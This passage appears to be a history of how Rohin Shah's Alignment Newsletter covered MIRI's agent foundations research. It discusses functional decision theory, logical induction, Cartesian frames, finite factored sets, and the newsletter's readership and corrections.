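Shah liked Rice's post. In the summary he drafted for the newsletter, he referred to "critics (particularly me)" and answered both questions. He thought a precise theory was pretty unlikely. An imprecise one might improve our understanding of reasoning, but it was less likely to tell us anything important and non-obvious about the systems people were actually building. He worried about HRAD because its benefits were indirect, not because it was mathematical. In the comments he told Kosoy that he was more optimistic about her work, which is highly mathematical, because her plans were about the AI system that people would eventually build. His later praise for Cartesian frames was consistent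 with this view, since he praised them for making ideas about agency clearer.

### Functional decision theory in issue #82

On decision theory, Shah sided with MIRI's researchers against their best-known academic critic, although the theories are abstract and he often said that he was no expert.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Three theories of rational choice all tell you to choose the action A with the highest value of

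V(A) = Σ P(S if A) · U(A, S)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world S, and U is how good the result is for you. They differ in what they mean by "if". Evidential decision theory (EDT) asks how likely S is given the news that you do A. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what A would cause. Functional decision theory (FDT), which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, asks how likely S would be if your decision procedure produced A wherever it runs, including inside a predictor's simulation of you.

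If the predictor is right with probability p, EDT values taking one box at p × $1,000,000 and taking both at (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking one box is better whenever p is above 0.5005. FDT gives the same result if the predictor works by simulating you. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in them.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill attacked FDT with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is there. You are the last person in the universe,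 and nobody will ever predict your actions again. Under FDT, you should take Left, because if your decision procedure produced "Left", the simulation would have produced it too, and there would be no bomb.

A short calculation shows why anyone would defend this. Suppose burning to death is as bad for you as losing D dollars. Someone who always takes Left loses D only if the predictor errs, so the expected loss is D × 10⁻²⁴. Someone who always takes Right loses $100. Before the predictor acts, it is therefore better to be someone who takes Left unless D is above 10²⁶. Once you have read the note, however, Left means certain death and Right costs $100. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory has to respect what he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you know the state of the world and the payoff of each action, you should take the action with the highest payoff.

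He also argued that FDT often has no definite implications, because there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It is computing something different from ours if the sign means "negative" there, but doing the same thing in different notation if the sign means "positive", and nothing in the machinery determines what the sign means. There is likewise no fact about whether you and the predictor run the same algorithm, so FDT could recommend one box or two depending on how someone chooses to read the symbols. The predictor also need not run anything like your algorithm. She might just know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. On the most natural reading, FDT would then recommend taking both boxes, although the appeal of taking one was a large part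 of the case for FDT.

Shah's summary in issue #82 left out Bomb and the calculators. He grouped the objections into two camps and warned that he had editorialised more than usual. Like Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, he felt he understood the objections and disagreed with them. On cases like Bomb, he agreed with Demski that we should judge a decision by how well it does under the probabilities that define the problem, and that FDT does badly only if we start from an event that almost never happens. He granted that nobody had a crisp concept of "logical similarity" between decision procedures, which was a real problem for anyone who wanted to program FDT into an AI or define the correct action in principle. But he would be "shocked" if the intuitive concept turned out not to matter in roughly the way FDT suggests, and he thought FDT could still clarify how one ought to reason.

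FDT's defenders make the same concession. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) present FDT as a solution to problems that defeat both EDT and CDT, but they acknowledge that a full specification will need a theory of logical counterfactuals and algorithmic similarity. Shah's defence fits his wider view, since he credited an imprecise theory with clarifying how to reason and had never denied that such a theory could.

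Part of the dispute is about what decision theory is for. In the comments on Shlegeris's November 2019 Q&A, Ben Garfinkel suggested that philosophers mostly ask what makes a decision rational, while AI safety researchers ask which procedure to build into a machine. Garfinkel was sympathetic to CDT but did not want anyone to build an AI that always followed it. On this reading, the calculation about Bomb supports building an agent that takes Left but does not settle whether taking Left is rational for someone who has read the note.

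### Doubts about updateless decision theory

In the same issue, Shah endorsed objections to updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT in which an agent sticks to the plan its earlier self would have chosen. Demski, who works on such theories, raised two difficulties. An agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of what it knows can learn by thinking, which is itself a kind of updating. And if two updateless agents meet, each tries to commit before the other does, which leaves them less time to consider what they are committing to. Shah repeated that he was no expert but found the objections "quite strong and convincing". He sided with MIRI researchers in both entries, against an outside critic in one and in the other against a theory that MIRI's own researchers had helped to develop.

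The entry on Demski's idea of "logical time" in issue #25 ends with a sceptical opinion by Ngo, which readers could easily have mistaken for Shah's. Logical time is an informal way of saying which computations depend on which. For example, if B predicts A by simulating it, B comes later. Ngo liked the idea as an aid to intuition but pointed out that if two functions always give opposite answers, either can be defined as the negation of the other, so neither clearly comes first. He was pessimistic about ever finding a formal definition of logical causation, for the reasons in his essay on realism. His view is compatible with Shah's confidence in the intuitive concept, but it gives much less hope of completing FDT.

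### Where the two sides stand

Philosophers still dispute FDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) explained why, as a journal referee, he had asked for major revisions to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which the editors then rejected. A leading philosophy journal did publish *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A later essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, also argues against FDT and maintains that decision theory is about which choices are rational, not how to program an AI. One reader replied on LessWrong that this was an attempt to win the argument by definition, and that many accomplished philosophers outside universities now accept some version of FDT.

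Ngo, whose essay Shah cited for his doubt, no longer holds the view he defended there. He has since written that his position has changed "dramatically" and that he now endorses something very close to what he had called rationality realism. He thinks we should treat sociology, ethics and related fields much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", meaning that evidence about economies and political systems can improve technical work on alignment, and vice versa.

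MIRI, meanwhile, gave up the programme, announcing in June 2024 that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team were leaving to continue as independent researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares had become increasingly pessimistic that the work would produce significant results in the time available, because AI capabilities had advanced so quickly. Their reason is close to the third point in Shah's reply to Demski, that even useful theory was unlikely to arrive in time, and it does not depend on whether a clean theory of agency exists.

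## What was left out, and what readers took from the coverage

Shah covered only part of the research on agent foundations. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he wrote that he often skipped good work in the area because it was hard for him to understand. When a reader asked for a yearly overview of the most important papers, he suggested picking them from someone else's annual review of the alignment literature, partly because it might include an agent foundations paper he had not summarised.

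### Titles without summaries

Shah kept a public spreadsheet of everything he sent out, sorted by subject. Its first 100 rows include 44 items under "Agent foundations", 14 of which have a title but no summary. These rows omit some of his agent foundations coverage, such as the *Embedded Agency* posts.

All but one of the 14 date from 2018 or early 2019. Most are technical posts about decision theory or about oracles, which are idealised computers that can answer questions no real computer could. Demski wrote four of them. Some deal with puzzles that Shah explained elsewhere. For example, he listed the post "EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles" without summarising it, four issues before he explained the $5 and $10 problem. Readers who wanted the proposed solution had to read the post itself.

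Even when Shah did summarise a post on decision theory, he sometimes gave the result without the argument. In Demski's Troll Bridge problem, from issue #63, a troll will blow up an agent that crosses its bridge if the agent's reasoning is inconsistent. Shah reported that a consistent agent can prove that crossing would get it blown up, so it doesn't cross. He called this strange but didn't explain the proof, which uses Löb's theorem, like the $5 case. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, the troll blows it up". Suppose the agent can prove C. It would then cross only if its reasoning were inconsistent, in which case the troll would blow it up. So if C is provable, C is true. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove C.

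Up to issue #43, 13 of the 25 agent foundations items in these rows have no summary. After that, only one of 19 lacks one. Shah later recalled that he had stopped sending bare links because nobody seemed to click on them. Later work he passed over may therefore be missing from the spreadsheet, and the higher share of summaries doesn't mean he was covering more of the field. By 2021 he was also choosing articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. He told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work, and said it was no longer as good an overview of the field as it had been.

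The newsletter did give steady attention to what counts as an optimiser. In a post Shah summarised in issue #22, Daniel Filan had pointed out that raising the value of some objective is not enough to make something an optimiser. By that definition, a bottle cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle, and your liver optimises for your bank balance, since you would earn nothing without it. In issue #105, Shah highlighted a definition by Alex Flint that avoids this problem. An optimising system moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. A growing tree meets this definition, but a bottle cap doesn't, because it will not refill a bottle that starts out empty. Shah thought this was significantly better than any previous attempt, and he liked that it did not require separating the agent from its environment. He also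 tried using it to explain several other ideas in alignment and found that it worked quite well.

### Logical induction

Logical induction came out two years before the newsletter began, and Shah did not systematically go back to summarise older work. Someone who read the newsletter from the start might have learned about one of MIRI's main results only through later posts that built on it.

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Imagine a contract that pays $1 if a mathematical statement is true, such as "the millionth digit of π is 3". If the contracts for a statement and its negation each cost $0.60, a trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and will owe only $1, because exactly one of the two is true. If the same mistake keeps appearing, the trader's profits grow without limit. A logical inductor sets prices over time so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make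 unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This condition rules out many kinds of bad reasoning, because each would give some trader such an opportunity. For example, if the digits of π look random to every fast trader, the inductor must learn to charge about $0.10 for a contract on any particular value of a digit it can't yet compute.

Issue #66 summarized "Markets are Universal for Logical Induction", a post by John Wentworth that built on MIRI's work on logical induction. MIRI had used a market to construct a logical inductor, and Wentworth showed that every logical inductor can be described as a market. In another entry in the same issue, a contributor credited as Flo gave a reason to care about this result. Some theories help people design an ideal agent, which requires showing that something with very strong properties exists. Others describe existing agents, which requires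 weaker results that hold for many agents. Flo put most of MIRI's work on embedded agency in the first group and Wentworth's theorem in the second.

Readers were more likely to hear about a follow-up if Shah already understood the work it built on. Issue #35 listed Diffractor's "Bounded Oracle Induction" by title only. Shah later highlighted Diffractor's work with Kosoy on infra-Bayesianism, but only once he understood it. By contrast, he explained Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets at length, and in the next issue he summarised Diffractor's extension of it to one kind of infinite set, noting that one direction of the main theorem was still unproved.

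### "Not my area"

In the early issues, Shah often declined to say whether a result mattered for AI safety. One example is a post on coordination in issue #16. Two agents each choose X or Y. They get 1 if both choose X, u if both choose Y, where u is between 0 and 2, and nothing if their choices differ. They can agree on a policy in advance, but then each sees only a slightly inaccurate reading of u and has to act alone. They should clearly choose X when u is 0 and Y when u is 2. At some value in between, each must be equally likely to choose X or Y, so they fail to match half the time. A shared source of randomness helps a great deal. For instance, if both use the same random cut-off, they fail to match only when it falls between their two readings.

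Shah called this a "cool result" that was easy to understand. He added that, as usual, he did not want to speculate about its relevance to alignment "because it's not my area". In the same issue he summarised a post by Demski arguing that observing an agent's decisions is not enough to fully separate its beliefs from its values, and began his opinion with "I am confused." These comments do not criticise the research, but they would not have helped machine learning researchers decide whether to spend time on this mathematics.

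### Who the readers were

The newsletter had 889 subscribers in April 2019. In his retrospective, Shah estimated that at most 100 to 200 of them were AI safety researchers, and he didn't know who the rest were. He looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, and two were AI researchers sympathetic to it. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in the subject, and he could not easily find another five. The other eight were students, people at AI startups and others interested in AI and existential risk. He was surprised that outsiders found the newsletter useful, because it assumed a lot of jargon, although he tried to make it accessible to people in traditional AI and at MIRI. He considered whether the summaries gave readers an illusion of understanding, but did not find this explanation plausible.

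Three years after the launch, the newsletter had 2,443 subscribers. The share who opened a typical issue had fallen from just over 50% to 39%, and the share who clicked on a link had fallen from 10–15% to 4%. The number of opens had still roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950, but the number of clicks through to the original articles had stayed at around 100. Shah suggested that clicks had not grown partly because he now explained an article's key ideas instead of just helping readers decide whether to read it, and partly because he covered fewer articles. These figures cover all subjects and exclude people who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter.

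In April 2021 Shah asked readers to rate parts of the newsletter on a five-point scale, from "Useless" to "This is amazing!" He received 66 responses, including at least one duplicate, from under 3% of subscribers. People in the field seemed much more likely to answer than others.

| Part of the newsletter | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| **Newsletter overall** | 4.47 |
| **Regular summaries** | 4.27 |
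| **Highlights** | 4.02 |
| **Opinions** | 3.95 |
| **Source of interesting things to read** | 3.91 |
| **Long summaries** | 3.88 |

The low rating for long summaries mattered for agent foundations, because the issue on Cartesian frames was one of them. The rating surprised Shah, since readers had told him without prompting that they liked the long summaries. With so few responses, though, the gaps between the bottom three ratings mean very little. Shah decided to write fewer long summaries and gave infra-Bayesianism as an example of a topic he might cover more briefly, but a few months later he devoted a whole issue to finite factored sets.

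Respondents most often said that the newsletter helped them keep up with the field, especially with articles that were not on the Alignment Forum. This benefit hardly applied to agent foundations, because 42 of the 44 items in the spreadsheet rows came from the Alignment Forum or its sister site LessWrong. Readers who followed those sites could already find this work, so Shah mainly added his explanation and opinion of it.

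### The risk of copied opinions

Shah feared spreading mistaken beliefs through information cascades, in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, and their agreement then makes everyone more confident than the evidence justifies. His main example in the retrospective was close to MIRI's work. He generally opposed what he called the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm of AI safety, after Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and had said so repeatedly. He was reassured that the paradigm still seemed common among researchers. This shows that he hadn't converted the field, but he could still have influenced newcomers or people in other specialities.

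One commenter thought the risk was very low because Shah clearly separated his opinions from the authors' views. Shah answered that journalists do this too, and people still agree with them uncritically. He worried mostly about researchers reading outside their own speciality, as most machine learning researchers are when they read about logical induction. The commenter also suggested having several people give opinions on the same paper, but no agent foundations entry has a second opinion. Shah wrote 27 of the 30 agent foundations summaries in the spreadsheet himself.

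Shah could not tell from readers' silence whether they agreed with him. In the first year, he got a comment on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks, not counting those from one colleague. He thought he might be right, or might only be telling people what they already believed. A reader suggested that people also had less reason to comment because Shah avoided strong criticism, so there was less that urgently needed correcting.

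### Corrections from authors

Shah often let authors comment on an entry before he published it, and he found that they were usually happy with it apart from specific details. He posted his whole draft on Cartesian frames as a comment under Garrabrant's first post. The published issue differs from the draft only in a few small slips of wording, so any feedback he got changed nothing of substance. In his opinion on the sequence, Shah wrote that observation requires "all the control to be in the environment", but noted that this phrasing was his own and that Garrabrant might not accept it.

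Shah was less sure of himself with finite factored sets. He asked for someone to check his section on orthogonality in particular, and in the published issue he warned readers that Garrabrant "may or may not agree" with his interpretations. The contents page of MIRI's sequence on finite factored sets lists issue #163 under "Applications and Discussion", which is some evidence that Garrabrant's side approved.

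In November 2021, Shah emailed Yudkowsky and Ngo a draft summary of their debate about the danger from advanced AI. The debate was not about agent foundations, but their replies show how much an author could find to correct in a summary. Yudkowsky asked Shah not to call the argument his "main" one, since he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. Shah had written that we should expect catastrophe unless we find a way to constrain the goals of an AI's plans. Yudkowsky replied that this was not how he thought about the problem, and that it ruled out other kinds of solution. He also denied that it was "plausible", though unlikely, that limited AI systems could do the alignment research for us. Shah had taken the word from Yudkowsky, who had called the idea one of the "more plausible" miracles, but he conceded that Yudkowsky had still called it a miracle. Ngo also made corrections, for instance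 that he did not believe limited AI systems were unable to destroy the world, because people might use them to do it.

Shah revised the summary before it went out. As he told them, a live debate is harder to summarise than a paper, and Yudkowsky is an unusually exacting reader. Still, Shah had tried to write only what each of them would accept, and had sometimes used their own words. His summaries of more technical work could contain similar mistakes that nobody pointed out.

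### What readers wrote about the theories

There is very little direct evidence of what readers learned from the agent foundations entries. More than a year after issue #163 came out, its forum version had no comments, while the transcript of Garrabrant's talk had 94. Readers discussed the theory under the transcript and raised at least one objection that newsletter subscribers would have found useful.

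Shah had told subscribers that time or causality can be thought of as flowing from smaller histories to larger ones. A commenter under the talk imagined ten envelopes with numbers inside. In one case, Alice looks in three of them and tells Bob, who then looks in the other seven. In another, Bob looks in all ten and then tells Alice what was in three. In both cases, Alice's knowledge depends on three numbers and Bob's on all ten, so her knowledge comes before his under the theory, even though Bob knew first in the second case. The commenter concluded that "before" means something like "depends on fewer basic facts". Garrabrant explained elsewhere in the comments that, in his theory, a variable is only the information it contains. On this view, what Alice knows is the same variable as the three numbers, whenever she learned them. To represent who found out first, the model would need further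 questions about when each of them looked.

Cartesian frames made a strong impression on Ben Pace. Reviewing the best LessWrong posts of 2020, he wrote that he had not understood the idea the first few times he read the mathematics, but that it clicked after he saw some examples and thought about it. Shah's issue consisted mostly of examples, but Pace did not say where he had found the ones he saw. He mainly took from the theory a lesson about his own life, that the more facts he treated as fixed, the less power he had to change anything.
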